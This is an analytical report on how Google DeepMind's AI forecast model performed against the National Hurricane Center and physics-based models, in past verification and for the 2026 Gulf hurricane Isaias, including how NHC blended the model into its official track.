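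At five days, the DeepMind model was about as accurate as the European model and slightly less accurate than both HCCA and NHC's forecasters. Its advantage was at one to three days, when its average error was 15 to 18% lower than the official forecast's. Cangialosi and colleagues write that it "slightly outperformed" NHC at 12 to 72 hours. That seems too modest for a difference of 15 nautical miles at three days, given that NHC considers a 5% improvement on its five-year average newsworthy.

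The same table can be used to check the extra day of lead time. The DeepMind model's error at 72 hours was 66.5 nautical miles. By interpolation between the table's lead times, the European model reached that error at about 49 hours, so the DeepMind model's gain over it in live use was close to a day. The official forecast, which the public was already getting, reached that error at about 63 hours, so the gain over it was about nine hours at three days' range, and almost nothing at four days. NHC's forecasters could consult the DeepMind model while making their own forecasts, so the official forecast isn't a purely human benchmark.

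In the eastern Pacific, the model was about as accurate as the official forecast up to 36 hours and more accurate after that. Its error was 57 nautical miles at four days, against 78 for the official forecast, and 87 against 112 at five days. There is no obvious reason why the model should do best at short range in the Atlantic and at long range in the eastern Pacific, so the difference is most likely due to chance. NHC issues forecasts every six hours, so the 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic overlap heavily and come from a handful of long-lived storms.

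On Atlantic intensity, the model and NHC's forecasters were nearly tied. The model's average error was lower at 36, 48 and 60 hours, by less than one knot each time, and higher at 12, 24, 96 and 120 hours. Lowry described the model as beating the official intensity forecast "across most forecast periods," which is more than NHC's table shows. The model did better than HAFS's main version at 48 hours, with an average error of 12.3 knots compared with 15.5. Errors of this size matter in practice. At three days, both the model and NHC were off by almost 15 knots on average, about the width of one Saffir–Simpson category.

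In the eastern Pacific, the model's intensity forecasts were worse than the official ones at every lead time, and worse than those from HAFS only at the longer lead times. Local 10's early report *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) had ranked the model first for both track and intensity in both oceans, but it relied on preliminary figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief.

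At short range, the model was particularly weak at forecasting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Lowry cites an analysis by Mark DeMaria in which the DeepMind ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but performed poorly closer to the event. DeepMind changed its tracker in September 2025, which may have affected the result.

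Much of this evidence comes from people who have worked with DeepMind. Franklin and DeMaria co-authored the *Nature* paper, as did two of the four people who wrote NHC's verification report. McNoldy, who was not a co-author, reported figures close to NHC's, which is reassuring. Track errors are also simple to calculate from archived forecasts, which leaves little room for generous scoring.

### Erin, Imelda and Melissa

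The model's first major live test was Hurricane Erin in August 2025, which strengthened by 75 knots in 24 hours and reached Category 5. Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) reports, from Franklin's figures, that the DeepMind model had the best track and intensity forecasts up to three days ahead, and that only HAFS did better beyond that. The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*, which draws on NHC's later report on Erin, also puts the DeepMind model among the best for track and intensity.

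But the model mistimed Erin's most important move, its turn north and out to sea. HCCA had larger average errors but predicted the turn better. A model with a low average error can still be wrong about when a storm will change course, which may be what people on the coast most need to know.

Lowry suggested that the model may have learned to minimise the distance between forecast and observed positions, even if that meant getting the turn wrong. That doesn't fit its training very well, since DeepMind scored it on maps of probabilities, not on how far one average track was from the observed one. Averaging the ensemble is a more likely cause, because when members turn the storm sharply on different days, their average turns gradually.

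Forecast models split over Hurricane Imelda in late September 2025, much as they would over Isaias a year later. *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a talk by NHC hurricane specialist Reinhart, describes long-range forecasts that divided into two groups, partly because Hurricane Humberto was so close by. NHC's early forecasts put Imelda closer to the southeastern US coast than it came. According to The Eyewall, the DeepMind model forecast the track very well overall. But the British physics-based model also correctly forecast a track farther east, so the split was not simply between AI and physics-based models.

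Hurricane Melissa did more than any other storm to build the model's reputation. It struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, tying the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall. Steering winds were weak, the models disagreed widely, and the storm's track depended on how quickly it developed. Four days before landfall, NHC forecast a major hurricane over western Jamaica, and its track forecast was off by only 11 nautical miles. Reinhart ranks the DeepMind model as the best performer on Melissa's track, comparable to or slightly better than the official forecast and far better than the other individual models.

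NHC's official forecasts of Melissa's intensity had lower errors than those of all the models, including Google DeepMind's, up to four days ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a tropical storm of 40 knots, NHC predicted that it would become a Category 4 hurricane. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping NHC make a "historic forecast". These results are compatible with that claim, but the model alone would have given a less accurate forecast.

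Wallace Hogsett, NHC's science and operations officer and another co-author of the *Nature* paper, said in an interview reported by the Californian broadcaster KION that performance over a whole season matters more than results from single storms. A Google DeepMind representative gave a similar warning about Melissa.

### The 2026 season up to September

The most recent scores before Isaias were Franklin's figures for storms up to 6 September 2026, which Lowry published in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The figures pool storms from the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The DeepMind model had the lowest track errors of the models compared and beat the official forecast by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, while HCCA's were the most accurate.

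The hurricanes in these figures were all in the Pacific, because Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane of the year. The model had already been especially strong at long range in the Pacific in 2025. The figures were therefore good evidence that it hadn't lost its skill since the previous season, but weak evidence about how well it would forecast a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico. The best evidence for Gulf hurricanes was still the test on two years of past storms, which included Milton.

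Franklin's comparison also leaves out both of ECMWF's models. ECMWF's AI model probably came closest to DeepMind's in track accuracy, since Local 10 reports that it also had lower track errors than NHC's official forecasts in 2025. But its intensity forecasts were no better than a simple statistical baseline. ECMWF introduced a correction for this in August 2026, but only for the model's single run, not its ensemble.

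Hurricane Lowell passed close to the western Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in early September. Over the last three days before its closest approach, the expected track shifted well to the east and suddenly put those islands at risk of a direct hit. The DeepMind model had substantially lower track errors for Lowell than any competitor, including NHC, but average errors can conceal inconsistency between runs. The model's early forecasts jumped erratically from one run to the next before they settled on the eastward shift, while NHC's moved steadily in the right direction.

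Franklin plotted the successive forecasts for the moment when Lowell was nearest to Hawaii and concluded that NHC had settled on the right track sooner than the model. The model's low average error is consistent with this because it covers the storm's whole life and every lead time. For people deciding whether to evacuate, the sequence of forecasts for one place and time can matter more. NHC deliberately changes its forecasts gradually because a sudden shift may reverse itself six hours later, although this makes the forecasts somewhat less accurate.

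## Where did each model send Isaias, and why did they disagree?

The physics-based models forecast a weaker, slower Isaias heading toward Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models forecast a stronger, faster storm heading toward Alabama or the Florida Panhandle. Lowry (2026) describes this split in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, a newsletter published a week after landfall. Forecasts from the week of the storm confirm that the AI models' tracks were farther east, starting no later than 7 October, but do not give a landfall point for any single model.

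### 4 to 6 October: a storm but no agreed track

On Sunday 4 October, Isaias was still an area of low pressure in the southwestern Gulf. Preite (2026), in *Tropics Check*, a forecast for a Tallahassee television station, gave it a low chance of developing and expected it to drift slowly north. A day later, Hernandez (2026), in *Eyes on the Gulf for Potential Tropical Development*, compared the two main physics-based models, which both produced a storm. In the GFS, the storm formed around Thursday 8 October near the Yucatán Peninsula and was somewhat stronger than in the European model. Hernandez thought it was far too early to forecast a track.

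The depression formed on Tuesday, two days earlier than the GFS had forecast. The later physics-based forecasts were also too slow, so the delay may have been present from the start, although one model run is weak evidence for that.

Lowry probably noticed the disagreement before Isaias formed as a depression on the afternoon of 6 October. The newsletter of 16 October mentions an early discussion of the disagreement and links to a post called *Odds Increase for Gulf Development*, a title that only makes sense if the post was written before the depression formed.

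The National Hurricane Center (NHC) already had the general shape of the track right in its first advisory, issued that afternoon. It expected the depression to move east or east-northeast for a couple of days, pass north of the Yucatán on Thursday and turn northeast by Friday. It was less sure how far east the storm would get before reaching the coast, so its first landfall range was wide. Klos blamed the uncertainty on wind shear and dry air in the storm's way. Both affect a storm's strength first, so from the first day the track forecast depended partly on how strong the storm would be.

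### 7 and 8 October: the models split

Before dawn on 7 October, NHC's forecasters expected Isaias to develop an inner core later that day. A storm needs this compact centre to become a hurricane. The forecasters predicted peak winds of about 109 mph two days later, according to Lapointe (2026) in *Tropical Storm Isaias Is Expected to Slam the Gulf Coast*.

At 10 a.m. Central time, NHC moved its track east. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), a later summary of that day's forecasts, reports that the AI models put the storm farther east than many conventional models did. The revised official track was still west of both GDMI, the DeepMind model's average, and HCCA, the weighted blend of several models. NHC also noted that the forecasts of a stronger, faster storm were on the eastern side. Forecasters had therefore seen the same pattern of strength,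 speed and direction that Lowry described afterwards more than two days before landfall.

The split was not purely between AI and physics. Many conventional models disagreed with the DeepMind model, but not all of them did, and HCCA, a blend of models, agreed with it. That agreement is hard to interpret, because HCCA's corrections for the models' usual biases could have moved its forecast east, and so could the DeepMind model itself, if the blend included it.

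The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 4* (2026) included a hurricane watch along with the new track. The watch, which means that hurricane conditions are possible, covered about 245 miles from Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida. Southeastern Louisiana got only a tropical storm watch, so NHC apparently no longer expected a hurricane to strike there. The physics-based forecasts Meszaros mentions for that area were probably from the first day or so, or from models that NHC had already begun to discount.

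Early on 8 October, the National Hurricane Center's Discussion 7 reported that the models' forecasts had hardly changed since the previous cycle and that the physics-based models were still to the west. The official track reached the coast near 87.6°W, almost exactly on the Alabama-Florida border. News reports that day gave similar locations. *Hurricane Isaias Barrels Toward Gulf Coast East of Louisiana* (Ferrell, 2026) placed landfall anywhere from the Mississippi coast to the Panhandle, and *Florida prepares for Hurricane Isaias as officials warn of major Panhandle impacts* (Sutton, 2026) placed it near Pensacola. Such reports generally follow the official forecast, so they provide little information about individual models.

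The table lists these locations from west to east, with their approximate east–west distance from the actual landfall.

| Place | Distance from landfall | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 210 miles west | Western end of NHC's first range, 6 October | Klos |
| Southeastern Louisiana and coastal Mississippi | 110 miles west or more | Physics-based models, early forecasts | Meszaros, Lowry |
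| Coastal Alabama | 60 to 110 miles west | Western part of the AI models' range | Lowry |
| Alabama–Florida border | 65 miles west | Official track, early 8 October | National Hurricane Center |
| Pensacola | 40 miles west | News report, 8 October | Sutton |
| Panama City Beach | 40 miles east | Eastern end of NHC's first range, 6 October | Klos |

The physics-based models must have moved east at some point, because every new run starts from the storm's latest position. By the morning of 9 October, Isaias was only 240 miles south of Pensacola, which left little room for a landfall in Louisiana. ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias takes aim at Florida panhandle* (2026) reported by then that landfall was expected on the Panhandle that evening. Lowry (2026) wrote that morning in *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast* that the big uncertainty was when strong upper-level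 winds would stop the storm from strengthening. Because Lowry was now more concerned with the storm's strength than its track, the models had probably converged during 8 October or the following night. It isn't clear which model run moved first.

### Was the DeepMind model right from the start?

The best support for Meszaros's claim that the DeepMind model was right "out of the gate" comes from HurriLab, a weather technology company that compared the models' forecasts after the storm. HurriLab isn't a neutral source, because its founder is Wallace Hogsett, the former NHC officer who co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

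Lowry reports HurriLab's finding that the DeepMind model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, more than three days ahead. Three days before landfall was the evening of 6 October, about four and a half hours after NHC's first advisory. Because the storm was so short-lived, "three days out" and "out of the gate" mean nearly the same thing here. HurriLab scored the forecasts afterwards, but the models had made them at the time, so hindsight could not have altered them.

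The claim about the place is less secure than the one about the time. Lowry says that the DeepMind model was the closest to Destin but gives no distance, and says that the AI models as a group pointed toward coastal Alabama or the Panhandle. A forecast for the western end of the Alabama coast would have missed by 110 miles. It would also have been right next to Mississippi, where some of the physics-based forecasts pointed, so an individual AI forecast could have been close to a physics-based one.

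On the morning of 7 October, the DeepMind average was east of NHC's official track, and early on 8 October the official track put landfall at the Florida border. If the DeepMind average was still to the east by then, which isn't stated in Discussion 7, it had the storm landing in Florida.

The model was on the correct side of the split by 7 October and, judging by HurriLab's evidence, had roughly the right arrival time from the first evening. Its first runs plausibly put landfall in the western Panhandle rather than Alabama, but the evidence for this comes from accounts written after landfall. The tracks that Google offers for download on Weather Lab could settle this.

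### The winds that carried Isaias

In Discussion 7, the National Hurricane Center's forecaster, Papin, described the two weather systems whose winds would steer Isaias.

A ridge, an elongated area of high pressure, was centred east of the Bahamas and building westward. Air flows clockwise around high pressure in the northern hemisphere, so the wind on the ridge's western side blows from the south. As the ridge extended toward Florida, this southerly wind strengthened over the eastern Gulf. Papin called the ridge the most critical steering feature.

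To the north and west, a trough, an elongated area of low pressure a few kilometres up, stretched across the northern Gulf coast. A second disturbance coming down from the Rocky Mountains would reinforce it, producing a sharper trough over east Texas. Air flows anticlockwise around low pressure, so the wind on the trough's eastern side also blows partly from the south.

Early on 8 October, Isaias was between the ridge and the trough, moving east-northeast at 8 knots. Papin expected their combined effect to turn it northeast and then north over the next day or two. After landfall, the trough would catch up with the storm and pull it slightly back to the west.

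In the official forecast, Isaias moved about 220 miles eastward in the 33 hours up to the afternoon of 9 October, then turned due north to the coast. Nearly all of the east–west movement came before the turn, so the landfall point depended on how far east the storm was when the southerly winds began steering it north.

### Why a weaker, slower storm would land farther west

Forecasters said the storm was weaker and slower on the western forecast tracks than on the eastern ones. They did not explain why, so the explanation below is inferred from the steering pattern and general principles.

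Speed alone affects where a storm comes ashore. If Isaias turned north at the same time regardless of its speed, moving a quarter more slowly would have taken it about 55 fewer miles east before the turn, and its landfall would have been about that much farther west.

A slow storm would also have met the trough at a different point on its track. In the official forecast, the trough pulled Isaias about 50 miles west during the twelve hours after 06:00 UTC on 10 October, when the storm was already inland. Lowry reports that the European and American physics-based ensembles brought Isaias to the coast at least 24 hours too late. In those forecasts, the storm was probably still over the Gulf when the westward pull began, and would have turned toward Mississippi or Louisiana before landfall. This would explain why the late forecasts were also the western ones, though the trough might not have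 affected a storm so much farther south in the same way.

A storm's strength affects its track because it determines which winds steer it. A strong hurricane's rotating column extends from the sea surface to more than ten kilometres up, and the storm moves roughly with the average wind through that whole depth. A weak or tilted storm is a shallower vortex, so the winds in the lowest few kilometres have more influence over it. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center use this rule routinely. When Iselle, a storm in the eastern Pacific, was weakening in 2026, they expected it to turn more to the west as the low-level winds took over the steering.

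The wind shear over Isaias would have made a deep storm drift farther east than a shallow one. Discussion 7 put the shear at around 20 knots from the west, which means that the wind near the top of the storm blew 20 knots more strongly toward the east than the wind near the bottom. If the average wind steering the deep storm included a quarter of that difference, or 5 knots, the deep storm would end up 120 nautical miles (about 140 miles) farther east after 24 hours, roughly the distance from Biloxi, Mississippi, to Destin. The quarter is only an illustration, but it shows that the effect could be large enough to account for the split.

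Isaias developed as the eastern forecasts required. Its winds were 45 mph on the morning of 7 October, and it was a hurricane by 10:30 that night. Radar early on 8 October showed that the vortex still leaned northward with height but was more upright than the day before.

Some of the physics-based forecasts may also have been weak because they were slow. NHC expected the shear to rise to 40 to 50 knots in the last 12 to 24 hours before landfall, and a storm that was a day late would have spent longer over water in that shear. The two effects could also have reinforced each other, because a slow storm would weaken, become shallower and then be pushed less by the faster winds above.

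Some physics-based models forecast a strong hurricane. Lowry reported that on the morning of landfall, both versions of HAFS, NOAA's fine-grid hurricane model, indicated that Isaias might reach Category 4, and one forecast winds of 140 mph for that afternoon. The actual peak was 120 mph. The "weaker, slower" description fits the global models, whose grids are too coarse to resolve an eyewall, but may not fit HAFS at all.

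### The same starting data, a different track

The DeepMind model and the European physics-based model both take their starting state from ECMWF. They began with essentially the same ridge, trough and young storm, yet they forecast landfall about a day apart. Sparse observations over the Gulf could have given the physics-based models a poor starting state, but that can't fully explain the difference.

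ECMWF and NOAA also each run an AI ensemble, and Lowry reports that both forecast the track of Isaias far better than the physics-based ensembles from the same centres. If NOAA's AI ensemble starts from NOAA's own data, as seems likely, then AI models did better from two different estimates of the starting conditions. The difference most likely arose from how each kind of model calculates changes in the atmosphere.

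This makes the argument about deep and shallow storms harder to apply to the DeepMind model. The wind speed it predicts does not affect its weather maps, so a high predicted wind cannot shift its forecast track east. Its grid is also coarser than those of the global physics-based models, at 28 kilometres compared with roughly ten. If a coarse grid always led to a shallow storm and a western track, the DeepMind model's track should have been the farthest west.

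The network may avoid this problem because of how it was trained. It learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which storms look too weak but move much as the real ones did, because observations keep correcting their positions. The network may therefore have learned that a weak-looking vortex moves like a full-depth hurricane. A physics-based model has not learned this relationship, so if its storm is too weak and shallow, its equations will steer that storm with the winds that suit a shallow one, and the error will grow with each step. This is speculation, but it would explain why an AI model with a coarse grid did better than a physics-based model with a finer one.

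Nobody has shown that this or anything else explains the path the DeepMind model forecast. Lowry told Meszaros that "we don't know why they might get a forecast right", and the University of Miami's Brian McNoldy said much the same.

To narrow down why the models disagreed, researchers could sort the members of the American or European physics-based ensemble by storm strength and check whether the stronger storms went farther east. If they did, storm depth would be a good explanation for those models' errors. Researchers could also weaken the ridge or delay the trough in the starting maps for the published DeepMind model and see how far the predicted landfall moved. Running the same changes through a physics-based model would show whether the two models respond to the steering winds in the same way.

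## How did the National Hurricane Center use the model?

When the models split on 7 October, NHC moved its official track toward the DeepMind model's track, but not all the way to it. By that evening, its forecasters were giving extra weight to two "aids", NHC's word for the forecasts they consult, whether from one model or several. These were GDMI, the average of the DeepMind ensemble, and HCCA, the weighted blend of several models. The forecasters still gave both aids extra weight early the next morning, when their forecast of the storm's strength was also close to both.

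### From a model run to GDMI

The DeepMind model runs in minutes but can't start until ECMWF has prepared the starting data, so NHC's forecasters generally use a run from an earlier cycle, as they do with the GFS. The "I" in GDMI stands for "interpolated", NHC's usual label for a forecast that a program has adjusted to make up for the delay.

The program compares the storm's actual position with the older run's prediction for the same time and shifts the rest of the track by the difference. Suppose a run from six hours ago predicted that the centre would now be at 91.9°W and would reach land at 87.0°W. An aircraft then finds the centre at 91.6°W, 0.3 degrees farther east. The program moves the remaining track 0.3 degrees east, which puts the landfall at 86.7°W, about 18 miles away from the original point. This removes the error so far but not its cause, so if the run has moved the storm too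 slowly for six hours, it will probably continue to do so.

The program also adjusts the wind speed using the storm's observed strength, which the network did not have. The GDMI forecast available for Discussion 7, early on 8 October, probably came from the run that started at 00:00 UTC, when Isaias was still officially a tropical storm. NHC upgraded it three and a half hours later. The night's aircraft measurements could affect GDMI only through this wind speed adjustment.

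GDMI reduces an ensemble to one track, but forecasters can also look at the individual members. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* includes a screen image from Tropical Storm Gabrielle in 2025 that shows the DeepMind ensemble and NOAA's AI ensemble together on an experimental NHC display. On the morning of Isaias's landfall, Lowry described output from a DeepMind ensemble of 1,000 members. GDMI may have averaged all 1,000, although Google was running more than one version of the model.

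### How HCCA makes its blend

Local 10 calls corrected-consensus models such as HCCA the guidance that human forecasters rely on most. A plain consensus averages several models and gives each the same weight. HCCA takes its weights and bias corrections from the models' past forecasts. In simplified form, for three models:

blend = w₁ × (F₁ − b₁) + w₂ × (F₂ − b₂) + w₃ × (F₃ − b₃)

F is a model's forecast, b its usual bias and w its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The numbers in this example are invented:

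| Model | Forecast landfall | Usual bias | Corrected landfall | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88.6°W | 0.4° too far west | 88.2°W | 0.2 |
| B | 88.0°W | 0.2° too far west | 87.8°W | 0.3 |
| C | 86.9°W | 0.1° too far east | 87.0°W | 0.5 |

The blend puts landfall at about 87.5°W. A plain average of the three original forecasts gives 87.8°W, about 20 miles farther west. A corrected blend can therefore fall well to one side of most of its inputs, either because it gives one model more weight or because it corrects for known biases in the others.

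The method depends on models continuing to make the same kinds of error. That is a reasonable assumption for a physics-based model that changes at most once a year. The method is harder to apply to AI models because developers can update them within months or even weeks, as Lowry told Meszaros, and the biases of one version may not carry over to the next.

### Practice before Isaias

NHC began using the DeepMind model in its official forecasts during the 2025 season. Wallace Hogsett, then NHC's science and operations officer, told the National Weather Service that NHC and its partners first tested the new AI models thoroughly, and that forecasters began using them as guidance after gaining experience. He described 2024 and 2025 as years of "learning and building trust in the new tools".

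NHC was still cautious about the model on 27 September 2025, when it forecast the track of the depression that became Hurricane Imelda. Papin, the forecaster who later wrote Discussion 7 for Isaias, had to choose between tracks close to the Carolinas and tracks that turned sharply out to sea. The storm had been moving more slowly than expected, which favoured the sharp turn, and Papin moved the official track that way. The new track was close to HCCA and about midway between the European model and the GFS, but Papin wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Discussion Number 6* (2025) that it was "still not as far south and east" as GDMI. Imelda did turn away from the coast, so moving the track farther toward GDMI would have improved the forecast.

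By August 2026, GDMI was part of routine forecasting. When the model tracks shifted left for Iselle, a weakening storm in the eastern Pacific, the National Hurricane Center (NHC) placed its new track between HCCA and the DeepMind average. The forecaster gave no special justification for using an AI model. Six weeks later, NHC used the same two aids for Isaias.

### From the first forecast to landfall

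NHC published thirteen regular forecasts before landfall, each with a discussion, and keeps them in a public archive. The numbering continued after landfall through *Post-Tropical Cyclone Isaias Advisory Number 16* (2026). The Weather Prediction Center, the federal office that had by then taken over forecasting the storm's remnant, issued that advisory on the morning of 10 October.

NHC's first landfall range, as Klos reported it on 6 October, included the landfalls predicted by both groups of models. By the third forecast, early on 7 October, the official track passed near Mobile, Alabama, according to Atmostorm's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026), a page that an independent website generated from NHC's data. Mobile is about 90 miles west of Destin. Papin also wrote the accompanying public advisory, which predicted rapid strengthening, so NHC was already forecasting a strong storm before it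 moved its track east.

NHC shifted its forecast east on 7 October, in its fourth forecast, but not as far east as GDMI or HCCA. According to EconoTimes, the eastern forecasts also influenced the coastal watches because they showed the storm arriving stronger and sooner. NHC could therefore act on the possibility that the AI models were right without adopting their landfall point.

EconoTimes reported that NHC "continued to give greater weight to GDMI and HCCA" in its sixth forecast, at 10 p.m. The word "continued" suggests that NHC had been giving them extra weight since the afternoon forecast or earlier.

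Papin used similar language six hours later in Discussion 7, writing that the National Hurricane Center's track forecast was very close to the previous one and "continues to lead [presumably 'lean'] more on" GDMI and HCCA. Papin's stated reason was that these two had been "our best performing track guidance this year". Papin cited their performance over the season as a whole and did not argue that the physics-based models had misjudged the ridge or the trough steering Isaias.

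Franklin's figures for the season, published by Local 10, support that reason for using GDMI, but all the hurricanes they cover were in the Pacific. NHC was therefore assuming that the model's skill would carry over to a young hurricane in the Gulf.

NHC also used GDMI to forecast how strong Isaias would become. Discussion 7 predicted winds of 95 knots within a day, just below Category 3. Papin noted that this intensity forecast was near the top of the models' range and close to the HCCA and GDMI forecasts. He also had physical reasons for it, since the sea surface was at 30°C, the air was moist, and the storm had been strengthening despite the wind shear.

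By the morning of 9 October, the main question was when the storm would start to weaken. Lowry wrote that the latest DeepMind runs kept Isaias at or near its peak strength until a few hours before landfall, and that both versions of HAFS, a physics-based model, also delayed the weakening. NHC raised its forecasts of storm surge and other hazards that morning because a stronger landfall had become more likely. The DeepMind model probably contributed to that decision, but so did HAFS and an aircraft that had just measured winds of 120 mph. Lowry's account is not enough to separate their effects.

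### Were GDMI and HCCA independent of each other?

Agreement between two forecast aids adds evidence only if one can be wrong when the other is right. If GDMI was an input to HCCA in 2026, the two agreed on Isaias partly because HCCA's forecast included GDMI's.

In the invented example above, suppose model C is GDMI. Without it, and with the other two weights scaled up to 0.4 and 0.6, the blend would put landfall at 88.0°W, about 63 miles from C's forecast. Including C narrows the gap to 35 miles, which makes the blend appear to support C much more strongly even though the other models' forecasts haven't changed. This can also have a large effect on the official forecast. A forecaster who averaged C and the blend would seem to give C half the weight but would actually give it about three-quarters.

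GDMI does not appear to have been an important input to HCCA in 2025. In the Imelda forecast, HCCA was close to the midpoint between the two main physics-based models and well short of GDMI. Over the season, HCCA's average three-day track error was also about 20 nautical miles larger than GDMI's, which would be surprising if GDMI had made up much of the blend. GDMI had no earlier live season from which to calculate a weight.

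It is unclear whether HCCA included GDMI in 2026. In June, Local 10 still described the corrected-consensus models as blends of "the best physics-based forecast models", which suggests that it did not. The forecasts for Isaias suggest otherwise. On 7 October HCCA was east of the official track, along with GDMI, while many conventional models were farther west. A blend of physics-based models alone could also have produced that track if its corrections were large or if some of its inputs were already in the east. HAFS may have been one of those inputs, since it forecast a strong storm and the stronger forecasts were generally the eastern ones. Adding GDMI to the blend would be a simpler explanation. By 2026, a full season of live forecasts and tests on two earlier years of storms were available for setting GDMI's weight.

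A list of HCCA's inputs for 2026 would settle this. Without one, HCCA's position only weakly supports the DeepMind track. The two aids differed in the 2026 Iselle forecast, so HCCA was at least not a copy of GDMI.

### Why NHC did not simply follow the best model

GDMI's track forecasts were more accurate than NHC's own at most lead times in 2025, and they were still ahead for 2026 in the preliminary figures that Lowry published a week after Isaias. NHC's tracks would therefore have been better on average if it had copied GDMI's.

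Hogsett still advised the public to follow the official forecast, telling the National Weather Service that over many storms it is "the most skillful and consistent" and surpasses any single model. On track accuracy, this conflicts with NHC's own figures for the 2025 Atlantic season, when GDMI had a lower average error than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The claim about consistency is easier to defend, and the official intensity forecasts were at least as good as GDMI's at several lead times.

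There is also a mathematical case for blending, even when one model is clearly better. If two forecasts have independent errors and no bias, the combination with the smallest error gives the better one a weight of

weight on DeepMind = E² / (E² + D²)

where D is the DeepMind model's typical error and E the other model's. This is the same rule that data assimilation uses to combine a forecast with an observation. In the 2025 Atlantic season the three-day track errors were about 67 nautical miles for the DeepMind model and 103 for the European physics-based model. The formula then gives the DeepMind model a weight of 70%, and the blend has a typical error of about 56 nautical miles, better than either model alone.

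The gain from blending depends on how independent the models' errors are. Hogsett argued that AI and physics-based models are complementary because they work differently and so make different types of error. But the DeepMind and European models share ECMWF's starting data, and an error in that data affects both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the DeepMind model would rise to nearly 90%, and blending would reduce the DeepMind model's error by only about one nautical mile. With a stronger correlation, forecasters would do best to ignore the European model. NHC's blending is therefore sensible in principle, but the right amount has to be determined from data and may have changed since the DeepMind model arrived.

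NHC Director Michael Brennan told Meszaros that continuity was another reason not to copy a model. A model's forecast can change drastically from one update to the next, and forecasters have to turn it into guidance that people can act on. For example, three successive runs might put landfall near Mobile, then at Destin, 90 miles farther east, then near Pensacola, 40 miles back to the west. An office that published each run would tell Destin to expect a direct hit, then change that forecast six hours later. If it moved only halfway toward each new run, its landfall point would shift 45 miles east and then about 2 miles more, ending very close to the latest run without reversing direction.

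The drawback is that the forecast lags when the first shift is correct. If the second and third runs both point to Destin, an office that moves halfway is still more than 20 miles short after twelve hours. That delay may not matter much for a storm that takes a week to cross the Atlantic, but Isaias went from depression to landfall in little more than three days. Averaging a large ensemble also removes some of the random variation between runs, so forecasters have less reason to hold back from a shift in GDMI than from a shift in a single run. They still have some reason for caution, because the DeepMind model's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell had jumped around only a month before.

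Continuity explains the fourth forecast for Isaias well, since NHC moved its track only part of the way toward GDMI and HCCA. It explains Discussion 7 less well, because Papin left the track almost where it was, even though NHC had had three more forecasts in which to catch up and the models had barely changed since the previous cycle. Either GDMI was already close to the official track, or Papin was deliberately keeping the track some distance from GDMI's and still giving the physics-based models some weight.

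### Did NHC lean heavily on the DeepMind model?

It is fair to say that NHC "leaned heavily" on GDMI and HCCA together in its track forecasts from the evening of 7 October to the following morning. With a hurricane approaching a populated coast, it preferred them to a group of physics-based models that included some of the most established in the world. But the phrase overstates how much NHC relied on the DeepMind model alone. Papin named two aids, one of them a blend of several models, and used the word "more", which indicates a preference but not how strong it was.

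The official track of early 8 October, which reached the coast near 87.6°W, allows a rough estimate of GDMI's influence. If the physics-based models then put landfall at the Mississippi–Alabama border (88.4°W) and GDMI put it at Destin (86.5°W), the official landfall point was about 40% of the way from the physics-based forecast to GDMI's. If the physics-based models still put it near southeastern Louisiana (89.0°W) and GDMI put it near Pensacola (87.2°W), the official point was nearly 80% of the way. These four model positions are assumptions, chosen to fit what meteorologists said about each group. Anywhere in that range, GDMI had a large influence on the official track, but the physics-based models still kept the track west of GDMI's.

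## How accurate were the forecasts of the path and the landfall?

The DeepMind model had the most accurate ensemble forecasts of Isaias's track, followed by the AI ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA. The physics-based ensembles from the same two centres were far less accurate. HurriLab, Wallace Hogsett's company, produced this ranking, and Lowry published it on 16 October, a week after landfall. HurriLab graded only ensembles, so its comparison leaves out NHC's own forecast, HCCA and the single runs of the HAFS hurricane models. Based on NHC's published positions, its official forecast from early on 8 October was off by about 61 nautical miles (70 miles, or 114 kilometres) at the time of landfall, somewhat more than NHC's average error at that lead time.

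### Three groups of ensembles

HurriLab scored each ensemble at several lead times. The versions of the DeepMind model had the lowest (best) scores at every lead time and were almost tied with one another. ECMWF's AI ensemble, launched in July 2025, and NOAA's, launched that December, came next. Both beat their own centre's physics-based ensemble by a wide margin. Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane since NOAA's AI ensemble went into service.

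According to Lowry, the physics-based ensembles had track errors "more than double the five-year average". NHC's official forecasts had average track errors of 59 nautical miles at two days and 90 at three from 2020 to 2024, according to Cangialosi and colleagues. If Lowry meant that average, the ensembles missed by more than 117 nautical miles at two days and 180 at three. If Lowry meant the models' own averages, which are usually larger than NHC's, the errors were probably larger still.

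The DeepMind versions that HurriLab compared probably included both WeatherNext 3 and WeatherNext Cyclones, because Local 10 published an image of Weather Lab from 10 September with storm tracks from an experimental WeatherNext 3 ensemble. The versions did about equally well, so which one NHC was receiving matters little for the track. Their agreement adds little evidence, though, because they came from the same laboratory and were all forecasting the same storm.

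### What the fair energy score measures

HurriLab's measure, the fair energy score, grades a whole ensemble and not just its average track:

score = average distance of the members from the truth − ½ × average distance between two different members

This is the CRPS, the score DeepMind uses in training, but it uses distances on a map instead of differences between single numbers. In the invented examples below, three members each predict a landfall point, given in kilometres east of the true one, so a negative number means the point is too far west.

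| Members' landfall points | Average distance from the truth | Half the average distance between members | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −300, −250, −200 | 250 | 33 | 217 |
| −250, −250, −250 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| −40, −20, 30 | 30 | 23 | 7 |

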